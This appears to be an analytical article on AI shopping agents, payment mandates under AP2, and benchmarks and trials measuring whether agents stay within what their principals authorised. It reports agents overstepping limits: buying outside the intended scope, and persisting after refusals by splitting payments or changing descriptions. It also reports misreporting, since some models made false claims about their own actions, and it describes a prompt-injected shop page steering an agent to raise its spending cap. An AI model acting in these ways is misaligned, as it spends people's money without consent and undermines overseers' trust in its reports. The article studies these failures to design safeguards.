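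OpenAI revised the system card on 9 September to say that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and to identify which evaluations it constructed after training. Those evaluations are better evidence that the disposition generalises, because the developers could not have tuned the training to them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that an outside evaluator, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations.

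### When shops and models change

Even an accurate test result describes shops as they were when somebody built the test. Merchants redesign their checkouts, add fees and change their prices. For example, an agent that has learned to treat a 60% discount as a warning sign will meet hundreds of genuine discounts of that size on Black Friday.

Sellers will also adapt to the agents. Online shops routinely show different versions of a page to different visitors and keep the one that sells most. If agents accept a paid membership slightly more often when the page lists it as a delivery option, shops will keep that version, even if nobody there meant to deceive an agent. Through ordinary sales testing, shops can therefore end up favouring pages on which an agent's judgement fails, and such pages can become common. A test set built beforehand is unlikely to include them.

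The agent may also change. If OpenAI moves dots to a later model, the September results will no longer describe the agent spending the principal's money, even if the app looks the same.

### Why AP2 constrains well-behaved agents

AP2, a protocol for payments made by AI agents, does not rely on an agent's good disposition. Its *Agent Authorization* states that "even well-behaving Agents" need tighter constraints than a normal authorisation system places on human users. It attributes this to the agents' "non-deterministic processes", meaning that the same request can lead to different actions.

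Randomness alone is a weak reason for the constraints. Lamport's method allows a program to choose arbitrarily between possible steps, and he could still prove safety properties because the proof covers every choice. The spending program described earlier would keep to $150 even if the agent chose its purchases at random. A better reason is that nobody can predict what a language model will do with everything it might read, so any guarantee has to come from a part of the system simple enough to analyse. In AP2, a merchant or payment provider checks a signed record of the user's limits before it accepts the agent's request.

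### What the agent's judgement adds

Even software that perfectly enforces all five external limits in the shoe example will approve purchase (c). Only the agent's judgement or a person's review can prevent that mistake. A well-disposed agent would remember the words "no subscription", find the renewing membership in the terms, and either remove it or ask the user.

A limit on recurring charges would block (c) if the shop declares the charge in a form software can read. But the agent could still buy shoes that the principal cannot return, or a child's size 9. A sensible person would avoid both mistakes without a rule. A programmer could write a limit for each mistake once somebody had thought of it, but every new limit may also block some purchases the principal would have wanted.

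OpenAI aims for this kind of judgement in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the revised version discusses at length the need to follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction and to consider other evidence of what the person wants. The model should check when it expects the person might not endorse the request on reflection. An agent that did this reliably would avoid purchase (c). For purchase (d), the suitable pair from an unlisted shop, it would tell the principal about the shoes and ask whether to add the shop.

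The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, so it is weak evidence of how they do behave. OpenAI's aims can also change. For example, a revision made "Control and communicate side effects" a user-level principle, so a user can explicitly override it.

Judgement matters even for errors that the limits would catch. An agent that rarely attempts a bad purchase causes fewer refused payments and leaves its user with fewer alerts to deal with.

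OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour and describes monitoring as an additional layer. For a purchase that breaks an encoded limit, a principal should probably put the external control first, because comparing two numbers is more dependable than any training. For (c), OpenAI's order makes sense. A second model could review the basket before payment, but it would also rely on a trained disposition.

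### The employee with a company card

A firm that gives an employee a company card sets a spending limit, may block certain types of merchant, and trusts the employee's judgement about the rest. A manager reads the expense claims later, but the firm has no proof in advance that the employee will follow its expenses policy. If these controls are good enough for a person with $2,000 to spend, it is fair to ask why an agent should face tighter ones.

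One reason is that an employee who misuses the card may have to repay the money or lose the job, or both. An agent has no wages or career, so the loss falls on the principal, the provider, the shop or the bank. The threat of a penalty can still influence the company that built the agent, but that company does not decide on each purchase.

Agents that run on the same model may also all make the same mistake at once. A misleading checkout page will trick only some employees, because they vary in experience and temperament, but it could lead a thousand agents to accept the same membership in one afternoon. This matters more to a bank that has promised refunds than to a single household. An agent can also place hundreds of orders in less time than a manager would take to open an employee's first expense claim.

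An employee's record is a better guide to future behaviour than an agent's, because the employee will be the same person next month. A provider can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and the newer model may be worse at staying in scope, as GPT-6.1 Astra was. People also know roughly what to expect from other people. A person who can negotiate the sale of a keyboard knows whether they are at home, but Muse told a buyer "Yep I'm here!" while the seller was out.

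Some differences between an agent and an employee favour the agent. It has no personal use for what it buys, so it lacks an employee's motive to add things for itself. A developer can test ten thousand copies on a difficult purchase before any handles real money. Outside evaluators can also examine an agent more closely than an employer could examine an applicant. ITPro reports, for example, that OpenAI's evaluators may receive training data and saved versions of a model. A firm might reasonably trust a well-tested agent more than a new recruit to place the weekly order for printer paper, but less to deal with an unfamiliar supplier.

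### Combining disposition with external checks

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes "defense in depth", which combines alignment, sandboxing (running a model in a closed-off environment), safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. One layer may stop what another misses.

Suppose 1 purchase in 200 is an attempt to buy something outside the intended scope, and external checks stop 95% of these attempts. The remaining 5% is 1 in 20. The share of purchases that are both outside the scope and successful is then

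1/200 × 1/20 = 1/4,000.

A household that makes 200 purchases a year would expect one bad attempt a year, and one that succeeds every 20 years. A provider that handles a million purchases would expect 5,000 attempts, of which 250 would get through. Halving the rate of attempts would halve that number, and so would halving the share that the checks miss. (The calculation counts purchases and ignores their size, so a $5 membership counts the same as a $30,000 speaking slot.)

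The multiplication is correct only if the checks stop 95% of the attempts the agent makes in use. That figure is an average over different kinds of error, so it can be 95% even if the checks stop no errors of one kind. Suppose that 4,750 of the 5,000 attempts break an encoded limit and the other 250 resemble purchase (c). The checks stop all of the 4,750 and none of the 250, which gives 95% overall.

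The table shows what happens, per million purchases, when the mixture of errors changes but the checks stay the same.

| | Attempts that break an encoded limit | Attempts like purchase (c) | Number that get through | Number predicted from the 95% figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original mixture** | 4,750 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| **Training removes nine in ten of the attempts that break a limit** | 475 | 250 | 250 | About 36 |
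| **Membership offers become ten times as effective** | 4,750 | 2,500 | 2,500 | About 360 |

In the middle row, the provider could truthfully report that bad attempts fell by about 85%, but principals would suffer as many bad purchases as before, because the training removed only errors that the checks already stopped. In the last row, bad purchases rise from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 400 although nobody has weakened the checks. To lower that rate, someone must improve the agent's judgement about memberships, add a limit that covers them, or have a person review the orders.

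A shared source of information can cause the same problem. If the agent misreads a delivered price of $161 as $145 and passes that figure to the checking program, the program will compare $145 with the $150 limit and approve the order. The program might stop nearly every other overspend but still miss every one that begins with a misread price. It should take the total from the merchant or from the charge itself, so that the agent's error does not affect the check.

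Persistence can also undermine the calculation, which assumes that the agent gives up after a refusal. An agent strongly inclined to finish its task may try another shop, split the payment or change the description of the goods. If ten variations each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real variations are not independent, so the exact figure means little. A designer can avoid much of the problem by making the agent stop after a refusal and ask the principal what to do.

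## Testing an agent before it may spend money

A provider can estimate how often an agent attempts a bad purchase by having it shop in a simulated store before anyone gives it a real card. The provider needs this rate to predict how many bad purchases its customers will suffer. The estimated rate depends on what the tester puts in the store and how many purchases the agent makes there.

### Building a purchasing test

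A tester can turn the running-shoe purchase into a test by writing down everything the buyer wants and deciding how much of it to tell the agent. The opening message might give the size and the $150 limit but leave out "no subscription", which the buyer will mention only if the agent asks. The tester can then check whether the agent obeys the limits it was given and whether it finds out what else it needs to know before it buys.

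Models do worse when a buyer only implies what they want. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), a test with 662 shopping tasks, the average accuracy of seven models fell from 51.8% on tasks with at most one implied requirement to 27.2% on tasks with three or more. Adding requirements that the buyer stated did not have this effect.

The tester then needs a catalogue. It can include a pair of shoes that meets every requirement, or omit one to test whether the agent will refuse to buy. Either way, it should include near misses, like the $161 pair and the $145 pair with a paid membership. If nothing in the catalogue carries a recurring charge, even a perfect score is no evidence of how the agent handles memberships.

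The test also needs a simulated buyer to answer the agent's questions. Testers often use a second language model with the full list of requirements. *EComAgentBench* uses fixed replies instead, so every agent gets the same answer to the same question.

Software can grade the agent's final basket by comparing it with the correct answer. Testers often use another model to judge the agent's language, for example whether it described the shoes accurately.

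It is harder to grade whether the agent should have bought anything without asking. In *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), participants acted as the principal and chose the most they would allow: no purchase, a purchase after confirmation, or an automatic purchase. The study keeps all the answers, not just the majority's. This is sensible because if 60% of people would allow an automatic purchase and 40% would want to confirm it, an agent that buys without asking exceeds what 40% would allow. But the participants were imagining someone else's shopping, and they might be stricter with their own money.

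### The Visa benchmark

On 5 November 2026 Visa launched the Visa Agentic Commerce Benchmark, which tests whether a model can work out what a customer needs and make the right buying decision. According to Visa (2026), the first round covered 22 models from 12 laboratories. Each model attempted 15 shopping scenarios three times, for a total of 990 runs.

*Visa tested AI shopping agents* (Roberts, 2026) describes one scenario in which another AI agent played a customer who wanted a television. The customer mentioned a brand that a relative had recommended, but didn't volunteer that they had a budget, needed the set to work with certain video formats and wanted to play games on it. To pass, a model had to uncover every requirement and then either choose a suitable product or, if there was none, decline to buy. A model that guessed the right television without asking enough questions failed.

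The models passed 57.2% of runs overall, with the best passing 82.2% and the worst 28.9%. Models that asked better questions tended to pass more runs. The five that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2%, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest.

Of the failed runs, 54% still ended in a purchase. As a share of all runs, that is

42.8% × 54% ≈ 23%,

or nearly one run in four. Visa counts two kinds of failure here. In some runs the model chose a product that did not meet the customer's requirements, and in others it bought before it had discovered them all. A purchase of the second kind might have suited the customer by luck. The 23% is therefore the share of runs that ended in an unjustified purchase, and the share that ended in an unsuitable product may be lower. A further 20% or so of runs failed without a purchase, which wastes the customer's time but not their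 money.

The models were also inconsistent. They passed all three attempts at a scenario only 34.2% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 57.2% chance of success, the figure would be about 19%, but it is higher because some models are better than others and some scenarios are easier. Dividing 34.2 by 57.2 gives roughly a 60% chance that a model that passes once will also pass two more attempts at the same scenario. A single successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence that an agent can do the job reliably.

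The ranking of individual models is less certain than the overall result. Roberts reports that models from Google and Meta shared first place with 82%, a Claude model came third with 76%, and the highest-ranked OpenAI model came sixth with 64%. Each model had only 45 runs, so the gap between first and third place is three runs.

Reports in Taiwan give slightly different results. 聯合新聞網's *Visa 首創「AI 智慧購物評測」 測試通過率平均僅有五成* puts the pass rate at 56.6%, the share of scenarios with three passes at 33%, and the share of failed runs that ended in a purchase at 53%. A second article, 聯合新聞網's *VISA調查發現僅2成民眾信任AI智慧購物 正確性與穩定性仍不足*, repeats these three figures, so they are probably not one reporter's mistake. The difference in the pass rate is about six of the 990 runs. The averages for the most expensive models and for those that uncovered the most requirements are also about two points lower, while the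 averages for the cheapest models and those that uncovered the fewest are almost the same. Visa may have rescored one expensive model, but neither article explains the differences. On both sets of figures, 23% of all runs ended in an unjustified purchase.

Visa has a commercial interest in the subject. A benchmark that documents mistakes helps make the case for Visa Intelligent Commerce, a range of services that Visa sells and presents as an answer to consumers' lack of trust in AI shopping. But Visa does not make any of the models, and it lets the public replay the attempts, so outsiders can check its grading.

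The benchmark stops at the decision to buy, which is a more serious limit for anyone worried about unauthorised spending. Visa says it will add checkout, payment and order placement later. For now, a model could pass every scenario and still join a membership scheme at the checkout, or order the same thing twice, as Muse did with the hotel room in Santa Monica.

### Reconstructing what an agent bought

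*Agentic Commerce World* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated market with orders and payments, where some agents buy and others sell. Each agent has private instructions. For example, a buyer might be told to pay at most $100 for a coffee grinder, while the seller is told to accept no less than $90.

The agents cannot change the market's records directly. An agent proposes an action, and separate software checks it against the market's rules. If the action is allowed, the simulator records its effects, such as a new order, a payment and one fewer grinder in stock. An evaluator can later start from the saved opening state and reapply the recorded changes in order. If the result matches the original final state, the evaluator has reconstructed the purchase without rerunning the model or relying on its account, which may be wrong, as Muse showed.

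Ten models each attempted 200 tasks, 116 buying and 84 selling. Their average scores ranged from 65.9% to 85.6%. Each score is a weighted average of separate checks, such as whether the agent respected the price limit and whether it chose the best product.

In one task, the buyer could spend at most $140, needed a warranty of at least 12 months, and had to put quality first among products that met both conditions. Two products qualified. One cost $91 and had a quality score of 82, and the other cost $108 and scored 96. Claude Sonnet 5 bought the cheaper one. The market accepted the order because the buyer had authority to make it, and the reconstruction confirmed the payment. The model still lost 0.286 of a possible 1.0 for ignoring the preference for quality.

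That agent shopped badly but stayed within its authority. Fan and colleagues describe a more worrying run, in which the buyer chose a cheaper item with good reviews over one that met a required safety check. The market's rules allowed the purchase, so it went through, but the evaluator gave the run no marks. Like purchase (c), the order fell outside the intended scope even though the encoded scope permitted it. The evaluator detected this only because somebody had written the safety requirement into the answer key.

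An evaluator who checks only the outcome of a run can miss mistakes. The model lost marks in 861 of the 2,000 runs. Of these, 99 finished in exactly the same state as a run of the same task that earned full marks, so no evaluator could have told the two apart from the final state. Even with a record of every action the agents took in public, 45 runs were still indistinguishable from full-mark runs. Fan and colleagues point out that this measures the information missing from the record, not how often real graders make mistakes.

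If the question is whether one particular purchase was within scope, the final order may be enough. A provider estimating how often its agent attempts a bad purchase needs more, because an attempt that the market rejects creates no order. In 122 of the 861 imperfect runs, rejected or unsafe actions cost the model more marks than anything else. (This is not an estimate of how often agents overreach in real shops, since the tasks included selling and the researchers designed many of them to be difficult.)

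Another weakness of the simulated market is that every other buyer and seller followed a fixed policy while a model was under test, so no shop could adjust its offers to exploit the agent, as a real shop could. Successful reconstruction shows that the records are consistent under the simulator's rules, but those rules could be wrong.

### Measuring purchases nobody asked for

An agent can pass a test even though it buys too much. Suppose a customer wants one pair of running shoes and two pairs of socks, and the agent buys them along with some insoles. A tester who only checks that the customer got what they wanted will count this as a success.

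*Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) describes a test of whether a shopping agent fills the basket with the products a simulated customer wants. Before each conversation, the software chose a hidden target basket from a catalogue of 10,000 products. It also scheduled when the customer would mention each item, so that the agent wouldn't lose marks for missing items the customer had not yet requested. The evaluator then replayed every change to the basket and compared the result with the target.

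Let m be the number of items in the basket that match the target, counting each product only up to the quantity the customer wanted. Then

- precision = m ÷ the number of items in the basket;
- recall = m ÷ the number of items the customer wanted.

Precision is the share of the items the agent bought that the customer wanted, and recall is the share of the items the customer wanted that the agent bought. The basket with the insoles has a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 3/3. An agent that adds only the shoes gets a precision of 1/1 and a recall of 1/3.

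The researchers tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Qwen3.5-35B had the highest recall, at 0.85, and most often got the customer everything they wanted, in 66% of trials. But its precision was 0.89, lower than that of five of the other models. It averaged 44 tool calls per conversation, compared with a typical 25 or so, and seems to have found more of the right products partly by adding products freely. A customer who let it shop unattended would pay for the extra items.

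The model GPT-OSS 20B sometimes added the right item too soon, with 15.3% of its additions coming before the customer had confirmed them. A tester who checks only the finished basket would miss this. About 16% of Qwen3-30B's claims about its own actions were false, because the log contained no matching action.

These figures overstate over-purchasing in one respect. Each target is an exact product, so a different pair of shoes that the customer would have been happy with counts as unwanted. However, the simulated customer made the agent's task easier, because it knew the target basket and sometimes gave away an item's exact name when the agent failed to find it. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde cite a comparison in which simulated users were more cooperative than human users, and in most settings agents succeeded more often with the simulated ones. The researchers also measured what went into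 the basket, not what the customer paid for, and in a supervised purchase the customer could still remove the insoles.

### Trials with real buyers and sellers

Around Black Friday 2026, the advertising group Dentsu gave Muse and one of OpenAI's dots access to a credit card and asked each to make 12 purchases. The agents could spend up to $80 on a toy and $150 on running shoes or a kitchen appliance. According to Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access*, they placed 22 orders at Walmart, Target, Best Buy and Amazon, totalling $1,845.64.

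The trial exposed problems that a simulated store would probably leave out. The bank flagged four transactions as possible fraud, and Dentsu had to clear them by hand. One retailer blocked all 158 of the agents' requests to view its site. In two cases the agents paid a different price from the one on the page, so an agent that relied on the page could have exceeded its spending limit without detecting it.

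The dot also took more effort to supervise than a user might expect from an agent. It sent Daniel Knauf, the Dentsu executive who described the trial, more than 100 messages in a week.

Dentsu graded the dot B+ and Muse B-, using Claude to write the brief and judge the results. Users can learn little from these grades about whether an agent stays within what they authorised, because Marketing Brew does not report how many orders broke a price cap or included something unwanted. Dentsu also advises brands on how to sell through agents, and most of its published conclusions are about what retailers should change.

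Anthropic ran a trial called Project Deal in which agents represented 69 of its employees, each with a $100 budget, in an internal marketplace. The agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, according to Realtid's *AI börjar shoppa loss*, a Swedish report based on Futurism's account. On average, the employees rated their deals four out of seven.

One employee ended up with a second snowboard identical to the one they already owned. The purchase could have been within budget and correctly paid for, and no ordinary spending limit would have stopped it. As with the wool scarf, whether the agent was at fault depends on whether it had information about the first snowboard. To catch this error, an answer key would need to list what the principal already owns, and few testers would think to include that in advance.

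Project Deal was also an easy test because every buyer and seller worked for the same company. Its 186 deals are weak evidence of how an agent would handle a shop that profits from its mistakes.

### What a clean test can prove

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 test purchases and none falls outside the intended scope. Its true rate of violations could still be above zero. If the chance of a violation on each purchase is p, and the purchases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n purchases is

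(1 − p)ⁿ.

An agent with a violation rate of 0.1% has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of completing 1,000 test purchases without a violation, even though a provider handling a million purchases would see about 1,000 violations.

Statisticians usually report an upper bound instead of claiming that the rate is zero. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

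p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent's violation rate is at most 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 purchases without a violation.

| Test purchases, with no violations | 95% upper bound on the violation rate | Violations per million purchases at that rate | Chance of a clean test if the true rate is 0.1% |
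|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 12.7% | 127,000 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | Almost zero |

The top row has 22 purchases, the same number as Dentsu's trial. Even if all of Dentsu's orders had been flawless, the result would have been consistent with a violation in one out of every eight purchases. Those orders averaged about $84, so 30,000 of them would cost roughly $2.5 million before any returns. Testers who need large numbers of purchases therefore use simulated shops.

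If the agent commits one violation in n purchases, the upper bound on its violation rate rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester would need about 47,000 purchases to bring it back down to 1 in 10,000.

The formula also assumes that the grader notices every violation. If a model acting as judge catches only half of them, a test in which it finds none supports a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n. Testers rarely know what share of violations the judge catches. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, for example, compared two AI judges with each other but did not check either against human graders.

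Independence is the most doubtful assumption. A tester could reach 30,000 purchases by running 300 checkout pages 100 times each. If an agent's behaviour depended entirely on the page, the test would provide only 300 independent results, and the bound would be 1% instead of 0.01%. The clustering of passes in Visa's results suggests that repeated runs of a scenario are partly correlated, so the real bound would lie between these two figures.

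A tester can get more from each run by concentrating on purchases that are likely to go wrong. Suppose 2% of real checkouts offer a paid membership, and the agent wrongly joins 5% of the time when it sees one. This gives an overall violation rate of

0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

The tester would expect 20 membership offers and one violation in 1,000 ordinary purchases, but 50 violations if all 1,000 purchases offered a membership, which would make the fault hard to miss. If the developer fixed it and another 1,000 purchases with membership offers produced no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate for such purchases would be 0.3%. Membership offers appear in only 2% of checkouts, so they would account for at most about 6 violations per 100,000 purchases.

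This method works only for dangers the tester has thought of, and it requires a realistic estimate of how common each one is. A test full of difficult cases will produce more failures than everyday shopping, so Visa's 23% should not be read as the share of these models' real purchases that would be unjustified.

### New models and unfamiliar shops

The bound applies only to the agent that was tested. If the provider replaces the model, 30,000 clean runs of the old model don't set a bound for the new one. The new model may be worse at staying in scope, as GPT-6.1 Astra was.

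Rerunning the same test after each update will reveal a large change in how often an agent exceeds its authorisation, but small changes are hard to detect when violations are rare. An agent that commits one violation per 10,000 purchases would produce about three in 30,000, and an agent with twice that rate would produce about six. But the better agent would also produce six or more about 8% of the time by chance. A provider that updates its model every month might never collect enough runs to tell the two agents apart.

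An agent can also change even if its model stays the same. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde treat the tools, the stopping rules and the way the software presents information to the model as part of what they tested. A model's score on Visa's benchmark therefore may not apply to a shopping product that uses the same model with different instructions and a different payment tool.

The bound also doesn't cover shops that the tester left out, because it applies only to purchases drawn from the same mixture as the test. Real shops differ a good deal, even in whether they let an agent read their home page. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) examined 555 sites and found that about one in five did not.

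Agentic Commerce World shows how much a model's ranking can depend on the setting. On a second set of 60 tasks, with a catalogue of 785,022 listings, Mistral Medium 3.5 moved from ninth place out of ten to sixth, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from eighth to last. The second set also had a different mixture of tasks, so the size of the catalogue may not fully explain these changes.

A provider could let the agent buy unattended only from shops where someone has tested it recently, and require approval everywhere else. The test results would then apply to most of what the agent does alone. The principal could still get the suitable pair from an unlisted shop, purchase (d), but would have to approve it.

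## Turning an instruction into limits a machine can check

Limits protect an absent principal only if they match what the principal asked for, so someone has to translate the principal's words accurately into a form software can check. In the running shoes example, the translation omitted "no subscription" and added a list of shops the principal had never mentioned.

### From a sentence to a set of limits

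An agent first sorts the request into parts. *MACS* (2026) describes a shopping system that converts each message into labelled fields, such as the budget, excluded brands and required specifications. The system also adds hints that the user did not state. For example, it infers from "for my son" that the product is for school, which would be wrong if the son had left school.

Most requests mix requirements with preferences. *RealWorldShop* (2026) prompts its shopping agent to track hard constraints, soft preferences, negotiable constraints and unresolved uncertainties. In the shoe example, the $150 maximum is a hard constraint, while a remark that blue would be nice is a soft preference. An agent that treated the colour as a hard constraint would miss a good grey pair, and one that treated the price as a preference might buy the $161 pair. If the agent can't tell whether "size 9" is British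 or American, it should ask the user.

The agent then drafts the limits. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, it writes the contents of the mandates "after it has determined what task the user wishes it to perform". The specification leaves open how the agent determines this. (Google created AP2, and version 0.2 added purchases made while the user is absent, according to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that now looks after the protocol.)

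Before the principal leaves, the agent must repeat back what it thinks it should buy. The limits then appear on a trusted surface, a screen run by deterministic code with no language model involved. The principal reads them and approves with a fingerprint or a similar check. The trusted surface then creates a signed mandate.

### An agent that drafts its own limits

AP2 therefore lets the agent write the first draft of its own restrictions. This is convenient because the agent already has the conversation, and few shoppers would want to fill in a form to buy a pair of shoes. But if the agent misreads the request, the same mistake can affect both the limits and the purchase, and comparing the two later won't reveal it. Suppose a British buyer asks for size 9 and the agent assumes American sizes. It lists American 9s as acceptable and buys a pair, and the shop confirms that the shoes are on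 the list.

Hostile text can also affect the draft. AP2 treats every language model as a potential attacker, on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. The agent usually has to look at shops before it can list acceptable products, so it may read a malicious page before the principal has signed anything. That page could lead the agent to propose a $300 maximum or to list the attacker's shop as acceptable.

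The trusted surface guards against some of this, because it shows the principal the limits themselves and not just the agent's description of them. But ordinary code can't check whether the limits match the instruction, so the principal's review is the main safeguard against a bad translation. A principal who asked for $150 would probably notice $300 on the screen, but they are less likely to notice that none of the limits covers subscriptions.

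The provider could make omissions easier to spot by showing the instruction word for word above the limits. It could also have a second model draft limits from the instruction alone and point out any differences. The second model would not have read the shops' pages, so an attacker could not reach it through them, but it might misread "size 9" in the same way as the first.

### The shoes, field by field

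AP2 version 0.2 defines ten types of constraint, two for the order and eight for the payment. A mandate can also carry an expiry time. The table shows how an agent could encode the shoe instruction.

| What the limit should cover | How AP2 can express it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Running shoes, size 9 | `checkout.line_items`, with the IDs of acceptable products | The agent lists the wrong product or omits a suitable one |
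| One pair | A quantity of 1 in the same constraint | The shop sells an extra in a form that doesn't count as an item |
| At most $150 delivered | `payment.amount_range`, with a maximum of 15000 cents in US dollars | The shop makes further charges later |
| By Friday | An expiry time, or `payment.execution_date` | The agent pays on Friday and the shoes arrive on Tuesday |
| Approved shops only | `checkout.allowed_merchants` and `payment.allowed_payees` | The list excludes a shop the principal would have accepted |
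| No subscription | No constraint type | The order includes a membership that renews |

AP2 has no field for "running shoes" or for a size. The agent has to find suitable shoes first and list their product IDs, each of which identifies a product in a particular size. This makes the check exact, but a pair that comes into stock after the principal signs will fail it. Each entry also has a title for people to read, but the check compares only the IDs. If the agent attached the title "Road running shoe, size 9" to the ID of a different product, the principal could approve a sensible description and receive something else. A trusted surface could guard against this by looking up the ID in the shop's catalogue itself.

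The price is easier to limit, because the constraint applies to the whole payment, including any tax and delivery that the shop charges with the shoes. But AP2's documentation is inconsistent about units. Its table of fields specifies a whole number of cents, while the example below it uses a maximum of 100.50. A developer who copied the example's format would write 150.00 for the shoes, and a shop that treats the number as cents would refuse anything over $1.50. The opposite mistake is worse, because software that treats 15000 as dollars would accept a $15,000 order.

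A date limit can look right without enforcing what the principal meant. The principal wants to have the shoes by Friday, but the expiry time controls only when the agent may use the mandate, and `payment.execution_date` controls only when the payment may happen. Neither covers delivery, so the agent still has to check the delivery date itself. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish, and its sample mandate lasts one hour. A short expiry time limits the damage from a stolen or misused mandate.

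`payment.agent_recurrence` controls how often the agent may reuse the mandate, for example to order printer paper once a month for a year. It does not control whether a shop may bill the principal again under the terms of a membership, so it does not enforce an instruction such as "no subscription".

### Wishes that resist encoding

"Comfortable" has no exact test. An agent could replace it with a customer rating of at least 4.5, but highly rated shoes can still be uncomfortable. "Good value" depends on prices at other shops, which the shop checking the order may not know. An agent can use both wishes to choose which shoes to list, and the principal can review the list, but no verifier will check either wish.

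The instruction "no subscription" is precise enough for software to check, provided that shops declare renewing charges in a standard form. AP2 lets anyone add a constraint type by specifying its unique name, fields and evaluation method, so an agent provider could already define one called `no_recurring_charges`.

The difficulty is getting shops to support it. Under AP2's rules, a verifier must treat any constraint it does not recognise as failed. This is sensible, because a shop that ignored unfamiliar limits could sell the agent what the principal had forbidden. But if the agent adds `no_recurring_charges`, a shop that hasn't adopted the constraint will refuse even a plain pair of shoes at $147. Without that limit, the encoded scope again includes purchase (c), the $145 pair with the renewing membership.

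A shop that refuses an order can return an error called `unresolved_constraint`, and the agent can then ask the principal to approve that specific order so the purchase can go ahead. This would suit someone who hates subscriptions and has a phone to hand, but it would not help a principal who wanted an unattended purchase because they would be on a long flight and unable to answer.

The existing constraints can cover part of the gap. The `checkout.line_items` check requires the order to contain the listed items and nothing else. If the shop enters the membership as a separate item, the order contains two items where the mandate allows one, so the order fails the check. But AP2 does not prescribe what the shop's order record contains, so the shop could record the membership as a delivery option, and purchase (c) would pass. A one-time card should block the later charges, although the principal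 might still owe the membership fee.

### How often agents discover unstated requirements

An agent can't encode a requirement it never learns about. *EComAgentBench* tests whether agents find a shopper's requirements by splitting them across three places. Each task has ten requirements on average. About six are in the opening request, though sometimes only as hints. Another two are in a profile the agent can look up, and the agent learns the last two only if it asks a suitable question. It may ask up to ten questions and must recommend one product.

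All seven models did better on the opening request than on the other two sources.

| Model | Requirements met: opening request | Requirements met: profile | Requirements met: available only by asking | Average questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.6% | 72.8% | 68.6% | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 69.8% | 70.9% | 3.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 79.9% | 63.2% | 64.1% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 58.6% | 64.9% | 2.6 |
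| MiniMax M2.7 | 83.5% | 57.3% | 59.9% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.1% | 56.6% | 60.2% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 68.8% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 2.0 |

Almost every model read the profile, so the scores in that column are lower mostly because models failed to use information they already had. An agent drafting limits could make the same mistake, for example by reading that the principal wears wide shoes and then listing only standard-width ones.

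GPT-5.4 asked questions in every task, usually near the start. Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7 asked in only 10–20% of tasks, typically about halfway through. Opus still had the highest overall accuracy, at 57.1%, compared with 47.0% for GPT-5.4.

That doesn't mean an agent can safely skip the questions. Opus met 68.6% of the requirements that it could learn only by asking, but it asked in at most a fifth of the tasks, so it must have met many of them without knowing what they were. This is probably because all the requirements in a task describe one real product, so an agent that finds the product from the visible clues also meets the hidden requirements. A real user may have requirements that don't describe the product, such as avoiding subscriptions, and an agent would be less likely to meet those by luck.

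Another limitation is that the scripted shopper recognises questions by keywords. In the published example, GPT-5.4 needed five questions about a wireless charger to learn the minimum star rating, which the shopper revealed when asked about customer reviews. Missed keywords were not the main problem, though, since only 3.7% of 651 well-aimed questions in an audit failed to draw out the intended answer. The scores are a poor estimate of how well today's agents would do when buying shoes, because the products were mostly electronics and the test did not include GPT-6 Astra, the model behind OpenAI's dots.

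### When the agent should ask

Each question takes some of the principal's time, and too many would defeat the purpose of an agent. A simple rule is to ask when the expected loss from guessing is greater than the cost of the interruption. Let p be the probability that the guess is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of asking. If the answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

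p × L > c.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that it has misunderstood the shoe size. The wrong pair would cost the principal $30 in return postage and wasted time, and the attention needed to answer a question is worth about $1 to them. The expected loss from guessing is 0.10 × $30 = $3, which is more than $1, so the agent should ask. It should guess only if the chance of a mistake is below 1/30, or about 3.3%. If the shop refuses returns, the principal could lose the full $147, and the threshold falls to about 0.7%.

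If the principal is asleep and only one pair is left, c should also include the chance of losing that pair while the agent waits for an answer. The formula also assumes that the principal pays attention to the question. If they would notice the problem only 40% of the time, asking saves an expected $1.20 instead of $3, so it is barely worth the interruption.

The sixteen models in *Preference Is Not Permission* did not weigh these factors well. When their instructions encouraged independence, they bought in 91–99% of cases as the price rose from 12% to 90% of the user's stated ceiling. At 120% of the ceiling, they almost never bought. A clear number therefore worked well as a limit, but below it the size of the potential loss had little effect on whether the models bought. They held back from buying clothing that the user could not return 92% of the time when their instructions were worded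 cautiously, but only 17% of the time when the wording was permissive.

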